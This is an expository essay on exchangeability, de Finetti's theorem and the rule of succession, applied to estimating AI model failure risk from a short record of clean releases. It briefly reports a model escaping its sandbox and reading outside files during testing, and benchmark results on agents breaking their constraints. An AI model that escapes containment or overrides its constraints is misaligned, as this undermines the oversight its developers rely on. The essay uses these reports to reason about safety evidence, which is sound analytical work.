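# Exchangeability and the rule of succession for small records of AI model generations

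## How a run of AI model releases becomes a set of trials

Inference from a track record uses the outcomes of earlier cases to predict the outcome of the next one. For example, if a developer has released about a dozen generations of AI models and none has failed severely, one might infer that the next probably will not fail severely either. In the eighteenth century, Richard Price and Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has risen on every day on record. Laplace's answer, the rule of succession, turns a count of past outcomes into a probability for the next one. A later shortcut, the rule of three, gives an upper limit on the failure rate when the record contains no failures. Both rules require the past cases and the next case to be alike in some sense. This requirement is usually formalized as exchangeability, the judgement that the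 order of the outcomes makes no difference to their probability.

The running example is a hypothetical developer with twelve releases and no severe failures, so n = 12 and s = 0, where n is the number of releases and s is the number that failed severely. A run with s = 0 is a clean record. A "severe failure" can be any event defined before the counting starts, such as an incident in which a model causes deaths. The example leaves out much of what makes a real history hard to interpret, such as unnoticed incidents, models that ran for only a few weeks, and disputes over whether an event was severe enough to count.

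The inference appears in the literature on safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who infers that an updated language model is safe because people used earlier versions safely for over a year, and adds that such induction cannot guarantee future behaviour. Developers also argue from their earlier models. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took the lack of warning signs from its widely used earlier models as evidence that its training tends to produce models without dangerous goals of their own. It also wrote that this is "not a fully general form of argument" and cannot be relied on for all future models.

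### What a generation is

A large language model, the kind of system used in chatbots and coding assistants, is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the many numbers fixed in training. Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, the developer refines the network into something people can use, such as an assistant that follows instructions and refuses certain requests. A generation is one separately trained model that a developer puts into use.

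Product names are a poor guide to what counts as a separate trial. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Vetted organisations can get Mythos with some of those safeguards relaxed. Counting by name would therefore give two releases, although training produced only one generation.

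Successive generations differ in their training data. Anthropic trained that model on public web text, other public and private datasets, and synthetic text from other models, with a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. A successor will usually have a later cutoff and a different mix. Synthetic text can also link generations, because training one model on the previous model's output may pass on a flaw.

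Model generations also differ in scale and method. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international expert review, attributes recent progress to more computing power, better algorithms, and larger and better datasets. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers the same review, developers increasingly get improvements from post-training. Two generations can therefore have similar pretraining and still behave quite differently.

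Models also differ in their tools. One that can only return text has fewer ways to do damage than one that can browse the web, run programs or send email. Anthropic reports that in external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity. A chatbot without tools has no sandbox to escape, so a record of a dozen such chatbots without incident would have been weak evidence about this kind of event.

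AI development differs from the engineering in which safety cases originated. Aircraft software stays frozen after certification, as Lee and colleagues point out, whereas AI systems keep changing through retraining, fine-tuning, fresh data and wider tool access. The changes also come fast. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, ten weeks after the system card for version 5.1, and described an upgrade with better coding, reasoning and vision. A counting rule has to settle in advance whether such an upgrade is a new generation or a revision of the old one.

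A new generation does not always behave more safely than the last, at least in tests. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares an older and a newer model from each of nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, with a panel of four judges recording how often each model broke its constraints. The rate fell in five of the newer models and rose in four. The largest increases were 22.8 percentage points in the Grok family and 14.9 in the GPT family, and in both cases the 95% confidence interval for the change excluded zero. These violations occurred in test scenarios and are far from severe failures in the world, and nine pairs is a small sample. Still, the results are evidence against treating a new generation as a repeat of the last one, and against assuming that it must be an improvement.

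### Trials and probabilities

Applying probability to the record requires discarding most of this detail. Each generation becomes one trial, recorded as "yes" if it had a severe failure and "no" if it did not. A model that nearly caused a disaster counts as "no", as does a model that passed its whole service life without incident. A model that answered billions of requests is still one trial, because all of its answers came from the same weights and share whatever flaws those weights contain.

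The per-generation failure probability, p, is the probability that a trial comes out "yes". If p = 0.1, about one generation in ten would fail severely over a very long run of similar generations. No developer has a run that long, so p can only be estimated.

Trials are independent if the outcome of one does not change the probabilities for the others. If releases are independent and each has probability p = 0.1 of severe failure, two in a row are clean with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and twelve in a row with probability 0.9^12, or about 0.28. If releases are not independent, the same p can give a very different chance of a clean record. Suppose one hidden flaw, present with probability 0.1, would make all twelve releases fail, and that without it none would fail. Each release taken alone still has a failure probability of 0.1, but the chance that all twelve are clean is now 0.9.

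If the trials are independent given p, the twelve past releases help predict the thirteenth only because p is unknown and their outcomes are evidence about it. If p were known exactly, the thirteenth release's failure probability would be p whatever had happened before. Pooling means treating the outcomes of different generations as evidence about one common p.

Bayesian statistics handles the unknown p with two probability distributions. The prior describes what someone believes about p before looking at the record, and the posterior describes what that person should believe afterwards. A toy case has only two possible values, p = 0.01 and p = 0.2, with a prior of one half on each. Twelve clean releases have probability 0.99^12 ≈ 0.886 under the low value and 0.8^12 ≈ 0.069 under the high one. Bayes' theorem weights each value by how well it predicted the record:

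posterior probability of p = 0.01: 0.5 × 0.886 / (0.5 × 0.886 + 0.5 × 0.069) ≈ 0.93

The high value has the remaining weight of 0.07. The probability that the thirteenth release fails is the average of the two values under these new weights, 0.93 × 0.01 + 0.07 × 0.2, or roughly 2.4%. Before the record, this probability was 10.5%.

Much of the apparent reassurance from these twelve data points comes from the prior. Someone who began 90% sure of the high value would, after the same record, put the probability that the next release fails at about 8.8%. The two people agree on the record and the arithmetic and differ only in their priors. With so few trials, neither can expect the data to resolve that difference soon.

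A confidence bound avoids the need to choose a prior. If p were 0.3, twelve independent releases would all be clean only about 1.4% of the time, so a statistician may reject 0.3 as too high. The value 0.1 is not rejected, because a clean record would not be unusual under it. The 95% upper bound is the value of p above which a clean record would be less than 5% likely.

The 95% in such a bound describes the method, not the probability that p lies below the number calculated. If many developers each computed a bound from their own record, and the assumptions held for all of them, the bound would fall below the true p for at most about one in twenty. A Bayesian probability is a statement about p itself, such as "given my prior and these twelve releases, I am 95% sure that p is below 0.2." Similarly, the 1.4% above is the probability of the record if p equals 0.3, and it cannot be converted into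 the probability that p equals 0.3 without a prior.

### Three questions about one record

People who cite a clean record may have any of three questions in mind, and the record bears on them very unequally.

- How often did past generations fail, on average?
- How likely is the next generation to fail?
- Is this particular model safe?

The average over past generations is the easiest to assess. If the count is right, the observed frequency of severe failure is 0 out of 12, but the average risk the developer ran could still have been well above zero. If each of the twelve generations had a 5% chance of severe failure, none would fail severely about 54% of the time, so a developer could have a clean record through luck and not know it.

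Forecasting the next generation requires everything that estimating the past average requires, plus a reason to think that the thirteenth release belongs with the first twelve. If the first twelve models only answered questions in a chat window and the thirteenth will run a company's computer systems overnight, even knowing the chat models' average p exactly would not determine the thirteenth's failure probability. A larger sample would not determine it either, even if it contained a hundred chat models without a failure.

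Whether one particular model is safe is a different question again, because its weights already exist and people can examine them. A factory's defect rate helps a buyer judge a bolt they haven't inspected, but it no longer matters once they see a crack in the bolt. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, relied partly on such direct evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to commit sabotage. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, and said they would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already spent weeks in public use with no major incident. Those weeks would have been just as informative if Opus 4.6 had been the first model Anthropic ever released.

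Before a release, nobody has weeks of public use to go on. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper of July 2026, describes a substitute that replays real conversations with a model already in service. The evaluators cut each conversation off just before a reply and have the candidate model write that reply instead. They then estimate how often the candidate would misbehave, which can inform the decision to release. The old model supplies realistic situations, but all the measured behaviour is the candidate's, so the estimate doesn't depend on the old model's safety record. Because the method tests one reply at a time, it may miss trouble that builds up over many turns or through the use of tools, a limit that matters for rare, severe events.

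### The reference class problem

Even the forecast for the next generation depends on which past cases we count. A reference class is the set of cases whose frequency of failure serves as evidence about a new case, and every model belongs to many such sets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that severe failures occurred in 0 of 12 releases by this developer, in 3 of 60 releases by all developers, and in 2 of 10 releases that could operate a computer unsupervised. The developer's thirteenth release will belong to all three classes, whose failure frequencies are 0%, 5% and 20%. The cases in a narrower class resemble the new model more closely, but there are fewer of them, and the narrowest class, models exactly like this one, contains no past cases. Philosophers call this the reference class problem and have often treated it as a difficulty for those who define probability as frequency. Hájek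 (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the other main interpretations of probability face versions of it as well, at least where they give any real guidance. Hájek's remedy is to treat conditional probability as basic. On that view, "the probability that the thirteenth release fails" is incomplete, like "the distance to Paris", and needs a condition such as "given that this developer trained it" or "given that it will work unsupervised". The three percentages then don't contradict each other, because each has a different condition, but whoever decides about the release must still choose which one to act on.

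## Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

A reference class determines which past cases to count, but a count such as "no severe failures in twelve releases" leaves out the order of the outcomes. The count is a fair summary only if that order carries no information. Exchangeability makes this condition precise. A sequence of yes-or-no outcomes is exchangeable for a person who assigns the same probability to every ordering of the same outcomes.

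Suppose a model has three releases, each recorded as 1 for a severe failure or 0 for a clean release. There are eight possible sequences. Exchangeability requires the three sequences with one failure (100, 010 and 001) to be equally probable, and likewise the three with two failures (110, 101 and 011). It doesn't constrain the probabilities of 000 and 111, which have no other ordering. With twelve releases there are 4,096 sequences but only thirteen possible counts of failures, from 0 to 12, so someone who judges the releases exchangeable needs only thirteen probabilities, one for each count.

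The sequences in the earlier toy case, where p was either 0.01 or 0.2 with probability one half each, are exchangeable. The sequence 100 has probability 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.99² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8², or about 0.069, and moving the failure to second or third place reorders the factors without changing the result. Suppose instead that a developer's three releases fail independently with known probabilities of 1%, 5% and 20%, which rise because each model can do more than the last. Then 100 has probability 0.0076, 010 has 0.040 and 001 has 0.188. These releases are not exchangeable, because a single failure is about 25 times as probable in third place as in first.

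If releases are exchangeable, each has the same failure probability before any outcome is known. Barrett and Chen (2025) give a short proof in *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle*. With two releases, and 1 marking a failure, the first fails in the sequences 11 and 10, and the second fails in 11 and 01. Exchangeability makes 10 and 01 equally probable, so the two releases are equally likely to fail.

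Releases can have equal failure probabilities without being exchangeable. Suppose each release has a 10% chance of severe failure overall, but training on its predecessor's output passes on flaws, so a release has a 50% chance of failing if the previous one failed. To keep the overall rate at 10%, a release that follows a clean one must have about a 5.6% chance of failing. Writing 1 for a failure and 0 for a clean release, the sequence 110 then has probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, while 101 has probability of only about 0.0028. The order matters because failures tend to come in runs.

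### Why it is weaker than independence

Independent trials with the same known failure probability p are always exchangeable, since a sequence of n trials with s failures has probability p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s) in any order. Exchangeable trials need not be independent, however. In the toy case, the outcomes are exchangeable, but each is evidence about the others. The second release has a 10.5% probability of failure at the outset, which rises to about 19% if the first release fails and drops to 9.5% if the first is clean.

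A record is useless for forecasting unless the forecaster treats future observations as dependent on past ones. As Fortini and Petrone (2024) point out in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, someone who treats observations as independent gives the next one the same probability whatever came before, and so learns nothing. The dependence need not be physical. In their example, someone draws balls at random from an urn of white and coloured balls in unknown proportions, replacing the ball each time. No draw affects the next, but a white ball is evidence that the urn contains many white balls, so it makes another white ball more probable for anyone who doesn't know the contents.

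Exchangeability is thus a property of a person's information, so two people can disagree about it without either misunderstanding the process. Barrett and Chen distinguish it from claims about objective chance. Even if the third and seventh tosses of a coin have different chances of heads, someone with no evidence of the difference can still treat them as exchangeable. They may revise that judgement if new evidence shows that order matters.

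### The theorem

According to Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, the English logician W. E. Johnson explicitly assumed in 1924 that different orders are equally probable, and called this the "Permutation-Postulate". The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti then worked out what follows from it. The yes-or-no case goes back to a paper he gave at a congress in Bologna in September 1928, which Alvarez-Melis and Broderick (2015) translated into English as *A translation of "The characteristic function of a random phenomenon"*.

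De Finetti's theorem concerns an unlimited sequence, one in which the first n outcomes are exchangeable for every n, however large. For such a sequence there is exactly one probability distribution μ over the values of p from 0 to 1 such that any particular sequence of n outcomes with s failures has probability

P(sequence) = ∫ p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s) dμ(p)

where the integral runs from p = 0 to p = 1. The expression inside the integral is the probability of the sequence if the trials are independent and each fails with probability p. The integral averages that expression over the possible values of p, weighted by μ. In the toy case, μ puts weight one half on 0.01 and one half on 0.2, and the integral reduces to the two-term sum above.

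The theorem licenses pooling in four steps.

1. Someone judges that order would make no difference in a developer's sequence of generations, however long the sequence ran.
2. By the theorem, this person's probabilities for all possible records are the same as if p had been drawn from μ and every generation then failed independently with that probability.
3. A forecast is a ratio of two such probabilities. After twelve clean releases, the probability that the thirteenth fails is ∫ p × (1 − p)^12 dμ(p) divided by ∫ (1 − p)^12 dμ(p).
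4. That ratio is the forecast that Bayes' theorem gives with μ as the prior. For the toy case it is the 2.4% found earlier.

Pooling therefore follows from exchangeability without a further assumption. Anyone who judges an unlimited sequence exchangeable must reason as if there were one unknown p with a prior over it, or else hold probabilities that contradict each other. They don't have to believe that some process picked p. The theorem also lets us interpret p in terms of outcomes alone. As Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) explain in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, the share of failures in an unlimited exchangeable sequence converges to a limit with probability 1, and μ is the distribution of that limit. Uncertainty about p is then uncertainty about how often generations would fail severely in an endless run.

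The formula also implies that a clean release can only lower the forecast probability of failure or leave it unchanged. A clean release is more probable when p is low, so each one shifts weight towards low values of p. The forecast is unchanged when μ has all its weight on a single value, as it would for someone already certain that p is 0.1.

How far the forecast falls depends on μ, which exchangeability does not determine. Laplace chose a uniform prior, which treats all values of p as equally probable. De Finetti showed that the choice hardly matters after a long enough record, because under nearly any prior the posterior concentrates around the observed frequency. Twelve releases are too few for this, since the same twelve led to the earlier forecasts of both 2.4% and 8.8%.

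### Sequences that come to an end

The theorem can fail for a sequence of fixed length. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, repeat a two-trial example from the statistician Persi Diaconis. Exactly one of the two trials is a failure, with equal probability for each, so 10 and 01 both have probability one half and the pair is exchangeable. If the integral formula held, the probability of two failures, ∫ p² dμ(p), and the probability of two clean trials, ∫ (1 − p)² dμ(p), would both have to be zero. The first condition puts all the weight of μ on p = 0 and the second puts it all on p = 1, so no distribution μ satisfies both.

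The same thing can happen with thirteen generations. Suppose a developer plans exactly thirteen, and investigators learn that a saboteur has planted a catastrophic flaw in one of them. They don't know which one, and they are sure nothing else will cause a severe failure. Each of the thirteen possible sequences has probability 1/13, and reordering any of them gives one of the same thirteen, so the sequence is exchangeable. But each clean release leaves fewer generations that could have the flaw, and after twelve clean releases the thirteenth is certain to fail. The table compares this case with the toy case, in which p is 0.01 or 0.2 and the sequence has no fixed end.

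| Clean releases so far | Next release fails: one flaw among thirteen | Next release fails: p is 0.01 or 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7% | 10.5% |
| 3 | 10% | 7.6% |
| 6 | 14% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 25% | 3.4% |
| 11 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 12 | 100% | 2.4% |

Both columns come from exchangeable sequences with identical clean records, so exchangeability alone doesn't justify optimism after a clean record. The sequence must also be extendible, meaning that it could be the beginning of a longer exchangeable sequence. The saboteur's sequence can't be extended by even one release. If fourteen releases were exchangeable and the first thirteen always contained exactly one failure, then any thirteen of the fourteen would have to contain exactly one. This is impossible, because if the fourteen contain one failure, leaving out the failed release gives a set with none, and if they contain two, leaving out a clean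 release gives a set with two.

Zabell uses urns to state the finite version of de Finetti's theorem. For thirteen releases, there are fourteen urns of thirteen balls each, one urn for each possible number of balls marked "failure", from 0 to 13. Any exchangeable set of probabilities for the thirteen releases is equivalent to choosing one urn at random, with some set of weights, and then drawing all its balls at random without replacement. The saboteur case puts all the weight on the urn with one marked ball.

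This picture gives an exact forecast that doesn't mention p at all. Let w₀ be the probability, before the first release, that none of the thirteen will fail, and w₁ the probability that exactly one will. Exchangeability spreads w₁ evenly over thirteen positions, so twelve clean releases followed by a failure have probability w₁/13. Thirteen clean releases have probability w₀. Hence

P(13th fails, given 12 clean) = (w₁/13) / (w₁/13 + w₀) = w₁ / (w₁ + 13 × w₀)

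This is the clean-record case of a formula that de Finetti (1937) published in *La prévision* for any number of past failures. The saboteur case has w₀ = 0, so the forecast is 100%. If a person thought at the outset that no failures and exactly one failure were equally probable, the forecast is 1/14, or about 7%. If no failures seemed ten times as probable as exactly one, it is 0.8%, and if exactly one seemed ten times as probable as none, it is 43%. Nothing else in the person's prior opinion about the thirteen releases affects the forecast. The formula also covers cases in which past successes make future ones less likely. Zabell notes that the logician John Venn had raised such cases as an objection to the rule of succession.

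### How long the sequence has to be

In *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980), Diaconis and David Freedman bounded how far a finite exchangeable sequence can be from the case that de Finetti's theorem describes, given how long a sequence it can be extended to. If n releases are the first n of a longer exchangeable sequence of length N, the distance between their probability distribution and the nearest mixture of independent trials is at most 2cn/N, where c is the number of possible outcomes of a trial. For yes-or-no outcomes c is 2, so the bound is 4n/N.

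The constant depends on how distance is measured. Gavalakis and colleagues, who restate the result, define the distance as twice the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any single event. The probability of any one event is therefore off by at most 2n/N, which is half the bound. With n = 13, this is 20 percentage points if the sequence extends to 130 releases and 1 percentage point if it extends to 2,600. The bound is uninformative at 26 releases or fewer, since no two probabilities can differ by more than 1.

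The proof compares drawing from an urn with and without replacement. Draws with replacement are independent given the urn's contents, while each draw without replacement changes what is left, though only slightly if the urn is large. If one of 20 balls is marked "failure", the probability of thirteen clean draws is 51% with replacement and 35% without. If 50 of 1,000 balls are marked, the share is still 5%, but the probabilities are 51.3% and 51.1%. This gap of about 0.2 percentage points is well below the 2.6 that the bound allows. Other cases come closer to the limit, and Diaconis and Freedman showed that no bound could shrink faster than in proportion to n/N. *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025) also describes the gap as growing roughly in proportion to the fraction of the urn sampled.

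The bound applies to the probabilities of whole records. A forecast is the ratio of two such probabilities, so its error can be larger, especially if the record was improbable. Still, the perverse effect of the planted flaw shrinks quickly as the number of planned generations grows. If the saboteur had chosen one of a hundred planned generations, twelve clean releases would raise the next one's failure probability from 1% to only 1.1%.

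The further generations can be hypothetical, because the condition concerns what someone would judge, even though no developer will put 2,600 generations into use. The condition is met if order would still make no difference were the developer to continue releasing generations. People rarely have reason to think that the total number of failures is fixed, so that each failure leaves fewer to come, and without such a reason little prevents the sequence from being extended. For AI models, exchangeability is much harder to defend than extendibility.

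### Shuffling the release dates

Someone who judges the generations exchangeable would give a record of outcomes the same probability if the release dates were shuffled. If they learned that exactly one of thirteen generations had failed severely, but not which one, they would have to give each a probability of 1/13 of being the one that failed, and so 3/13, or 23%, to the last three together. Someone who would give the last three 50%, because those models could run programs and send email, does not regard the generations as exchangeable. Neither does someone who thinks the first three were more likely to have failed because the developer had less experience then.

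The assumption of exchangeability has to cover the thirteenth generation as well as the first twelve. Twelve chat models may be exchangeable with one another but not with a thirteenth model that works unsupervised.

Not knowing which way risk is moving doesn't make the releases exchangeable either. Suppose three releases have failure probabilities of 1%, 5% and 20%, either in that order or in reverse, and both orders seem equally likely. The probability that only the first release fails is then 0.098, the same as for only the third, but the probability that only the second fails is 0.040. The second is less likely to be the only failure because its risk is 5% in both orders, whereas the first and third each have an even chance of being the release with the 20% risk. The mixed results of the constraint-violation benchmark might leave someone unsure whether newer models are safer, but that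 uncertainty alone would not make order irrelevant. Statistical tests can help to some extent with the separate question of whether a record contains signs of a trend.

A developer's reaction to failure can also break the condition. If each release has a 10% risk until the first severe failure, and an overhaul then cuts the risk to 1%, the sequence 100 has probability 0.098 and 001 has 0.081. This small difference grows with the number of releases.

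The judgement also depends on what the person making it knows. An outsider who sees only thirteen code names might have no reason to prefer one order to another. An engineer at the company knows which model first had internet access and which training run used a new method. That knowledge may give the engineer reason to reject exchangeability, and the outsider can't preserve the assumption by choosing not to learn the same facts. One remedy is partial exchangeability, which treats generations as interchangeable only within groups of similar ones.

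### Norton's objection

The philosopher John Norton's material theory of induction holds that facts about the domain, never formal rules, justify an inductive inference. A rule that works in one domain may therefore be worthless in another. The same goes for the probability calculus, which applies only where background facts make it apply, as they do for dice, shuffled cards and coins of known manufacture.

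A count of past events can mislead, as it does with sunrises. The sun rises because the Earth turns, and only a cataclysm could stop it. The sun would rise every morning until then and never afterwards. To estimate the risk of a cataclysm, one would have to study the stray bodies in our part of the galaxy, because counting past sunrises would not help.

Norton's other example is waking up alive. US mortality tables give a 20-year-old man a probability of 0.998827 of surviving the next year, or a risk of about 0.0003% per night. For a 100-year-old woman, the yearly probability is 0.69845 and the nightly risk is about 0.1%. She has woken up on five times as many mornings as he has, but her risk is about 300 times higher. A forecast based only on the number of past successes would wrongly give her the lower risk.

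Norton goes further and argues that if we know only that there was a long run of successes, and not what they were successes at, we cannot say how probable another success is. Any prior over p would assume something that this description doesn't contain. One could try to assume less by considering every possible prior at once, but the forecasts would then cover the whole range from 0 to 1 however long the record was, so we would learn nothing from it.

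The reply is that background facts enter through the judgement of exchangeability. Before Johnson and de Finetti, defenders of Laplace had to argue that observing nature resembles drawing balls from an urn, and critics reasonably asked why it should. Zabell argues that exchangeability made the comparison unnecessary, because observations resemble draws from an urn exactly to the extent that someone judges them exchangeable. The observations in Norton's two examples are not exchangeable. Nobody gives "dead on Monday, awake on Tuesday" the same probability as "awake on Monday, dead on Tuesday", and if the sun stopped rising, sunrises would not resume at random. Facts about ageing and astronomy rule out exchangeability, so de Finetti's theorem does not justify a forecast from the count in either case.

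This answers the charge that the formal theory gives bad forecasts in such cases, but accepting it means conceding that de Finetti's theorem gives no reason to judge a sequence exchangeable. The theorem shows only what someone who makes that judgement must also believe. The remaining disagreement is over what the judgement is worth when no facts support it. For a subjectivist like de Finetti, it is enough that a person's probabilities are coherent. Norton regards such probabilities as opinion, and holds that applying a theorem to them does not make them evidence.

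Barrett and Chen take a position in between. They treat exchangeability as a revisable starting assumption with the same standing as induction, and point out that scientists routinely assume that Monday's electrons behave like Friday's. That assumption is reasonable for electrons because they don't change from day to day, but developers deliberately change their models between generations, often to alter what the models can do. Someone who cites twelve releases without a severe failure as evidence about a thirteenth must therefore explain what has stayed the same, such as the training method, the safeguards or the access the models have, and why those things, rather than the ones that changed, determine whether a model fails severely.

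## Laplace's rule applied to twelve clean releases

A forecast requires a prior over p, which exchangeability does not specify. Laplace chose the uniform prior. With this prior, if s of n releases have failed severely, the rule of succession gives the probability that the next one fails severely as (s + 1)/(n + 2). For twelve clean releases, this is 1/14, or 7.1%.

### The derivation

For the clean record, the calculation has four steps.

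1. The uniform prior has density 1 at every value of p from 0 to 1.
2. If the failure probability is p, twelve independent releases are all clean with probability (1 − p)^12. The average of this over the prior is ∫ (1 − p)^12 dp = 1/13, which is the probability of the clean record before the first release.
3. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior density is (1 − p)^12 divided by 1/13, or 13 × (1 − p)^12. It is 13 at p = 0, about 3.7 at p = 0.1 and only 0.003 at p = 0.5.
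4. The probability that the thirteenth release fails is the average of p under this posterior, ∫ p × 13 × (1 − p)^12 dp. Writing p as 1 − (1 − p) turns this into 13 × (1/13 − 1/14), which equals 1/14.

A record with failures in it requires one more fact, that ∫ p^a × (1 − p)^b dp = a! × b! / (a + b + 1)! for whole numbers a and b. The forecast is the ratio of two such integrals:

[(s + 1)! × (n − s)! / (n + 2)!] / [s! × (n − s)! / (n + 1)!] = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

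If one of the twelve releases had failed severely, the forecast would be 2/14, twice that for the clean record.

The rule adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary clean release to the record, then takes the frequency of failures. Without the imaginary cases, the estimated failure rate for the clean record would be 0/12, or zero. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) reject that estimate in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* because it would turn finite experience into certainty.

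The chance that several future releases are all clean is the product of the successive forecasts. For the next twelve, it is 13/14 × 14/15 × … × 24/25 = 13/25, or 52%. In general, the next m releases are all clean with probability (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). If p were known to be 1/14, the chance of twelve more clean releases would be only 41%. The rule gives a higher figure because p is unknown, and each further clean release would be evidence that it is low.

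### Where the rule came from

Zabell dates the basic mathematics to between 1746 and 1749, when the clergyman Thomas Bayes wrote part of it in a notebook. In 1748 the philosopher David Hume challenged readers to explain why past experience should justify any expectation about the future, and Zabell suggests that Bayes was responding to him. Price published Bayes's essay posthumously in 1764. Laplace reached the same method a decade later, apparently independently.

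Unlike Laplace, Price calculated the odds that the chance of a sunrise is greater than one half. The same calculation for twelve clean releases gives odds of 4,095 to 1 that p is below one half. These odds don't show that p is small, because a developer whose models failed severely 40% of the time would also have a p below one half.

Laplace took history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds of another sunrise at 1,826,214 to 1. Many later writers ridiculed the figure, but they tended to leave out his next sentence, where he added that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who popularised Laplace's work, called such probabilities "merely minima" that other knowledge could increase. De Morgan was thinking of natural laws, where further knowledge usually strengthens the expectation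 that a pattern will continue. With AI models, further knowledge can weaken that expectation, for example if the thirteenth generation will be the first to run without supervision.

### A fixed number of generations

The derivation treats p as a long-run frequency, but the rule also holds for a developer who plans a fixed number of generations. The Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier proved this in 1799 for balls drawn from an urn without replacement, and the philosopher C. D. Broad published the result again in 1918. They showed that if every possible number of marked balls is equally probable, the answer is the same as Laplace's, whatever the size of the urn.

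Zabell explains the coincidence through exchangeability. If p has a uniform prior, every possible number of failures in a run of N releases has the same probability, 1/(N + 1), which is what Prevost and L'Huilier assumed about the urn. If two exchangeable sequences of the same length have the same probability for each number of failures, they also have the same probability for every particular order of outcomes.

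The earlier formula for the thirteenth release, w₁ / (w₁ + 13 × w₀), gives Laplace's figure for anyone who thought, before the first release, that no failures in thirteen releases and exactly one failure were equally probable. They don't need to believe in a uniform prior.

W. E. Johnson stated the assumption of equally probable counts as a separate postulate in 1924 and extended the rule to more than two kinds of outcome. With t kinds, the next outcome is of a given kind with probability (s + 1)/(n + t), where s is the number of times that kind has occurred in n outcomes. A weakness of the extended rule is that its forecasts depend on how outcomes are classified. Suppose a developer sorts releases into "clean", "minor incident" and "severe failure", and all twelve are clean. The thirteenth then has a severe failure with probability 1/15 and an incident of either kind with probability 2/15,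 or 13%. If the developer had recorded only whether there was an incident, the probability of one would have been 1/14, or 7%, so splitting incidents into two kinds almost doubles the forecast from the same twelve releases.

Johnson later replaced this postulate with a weaker one, under which the probability of each kind of outcome depends only on its own count and on n. The formula becomes (s + k)/(n + t × k), where k can be any positive number. For the three-way record, the probability of a severe failure is 0.8% if k = 0.1, 6.7% if k = 1 and 24% if k = 10. The second postulate is easier to defend than the first, but it doesn't give a unique answer. It also doesn't help with a yes-or-no record, because the theorem requires at least three kinds of outcome, as Wagenmakers and colleagues note. With only two, the number of failures and n already determine the number of clean releases, so the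 postulate rules nothing out.

### How far the prior decides the answer

The uniform prior is a beta distribution. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior works like adding *a* imaginary failures and *b* clean releases to the record, so the first release fails with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). After *s* failures in *n* releases, the next one fails with probability (*s* + *a*)/(*n* + *a* + *b*). The table applies this formula to the twelve clean releases under four priors. The British scientist Harold Jeffreys proposed the second as another way to express ignorance, and it favours values of *p* near 0 and 1.

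| Prior | First release fails | Chance of twelve clean releases, judged at the outset | Thirteenth release fails | Next twelve all clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 7.7% | 7.1% | 52% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 16% | 3.8% | 71% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 89% | 0.9% | 90% |
| Beta(9, 1) | 90% | 0.0003% | 41% | 0.8% |

The highest forecast for the thirteenth release is about 46 times the lowest, though both use the same twelve data points. Even the forecasts from the two priors meant to represent ignorance differ by a factor of nearly two. Martin and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt both priors, since two people who know nothing should reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

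The clean record is still evidence about which prior is better. Someone with the Beta(9, 1) prior gave the record a probability of about 1 in 294,000, and after seeing it ought to wonder whether that prior was badly wrong. The record distinguishes less strongly among the other priors in the table. The Beta(1, 99) prior made it about twelve times as probable as the uniform prior did. A person who began with equal confidence in those two would now give Beta(1, 99) a weight of 92% and put the probability that the thirteenth release fails at 1.4%.

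Some people can't honestly specify a whole prior but are willing to commit to part of one. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) work out the most pessimistic forecast consistent with that part. They consider one piece of safety-critical software responding to a series of demands, but the mathematics is the same for a series of releases.

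Suppose someone is 90% sure that p is at most 1% and commits to nothing else. Before the first release, the worst case puts the other 10% of the weight at p = 1, and the first release fails with probability 10.9%. A clean record rules out p = 1. After twelve clean releases, the worst case puts that 10% at around p = 0.09, which is high enough to add noticeably to the risk and low enough to make twelve clean releases plausible. The thirteenth release then fails with probability at most 1.3%. If the person is only 50% sure that p is at most 1%, the limit is 3.2%. With no commitment at all there is no useful limit, because the prior could put all its weight just below p = 1. The pessimist needs some reason, independent of the record, to give substantial weight to low values of p.

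### "No generation will ever fail"

Under a uniform prior, no clean record can make it probable that failures will never happen. The chance of m more clean releases after n clean ones, (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), shrinks towards zero as m grows. After twelve clean releases, it is 13% for the next 88 and 1.3% for the next thousand. De Morgan gave a similar example in which, after 100 favourable cases, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all being favourable.

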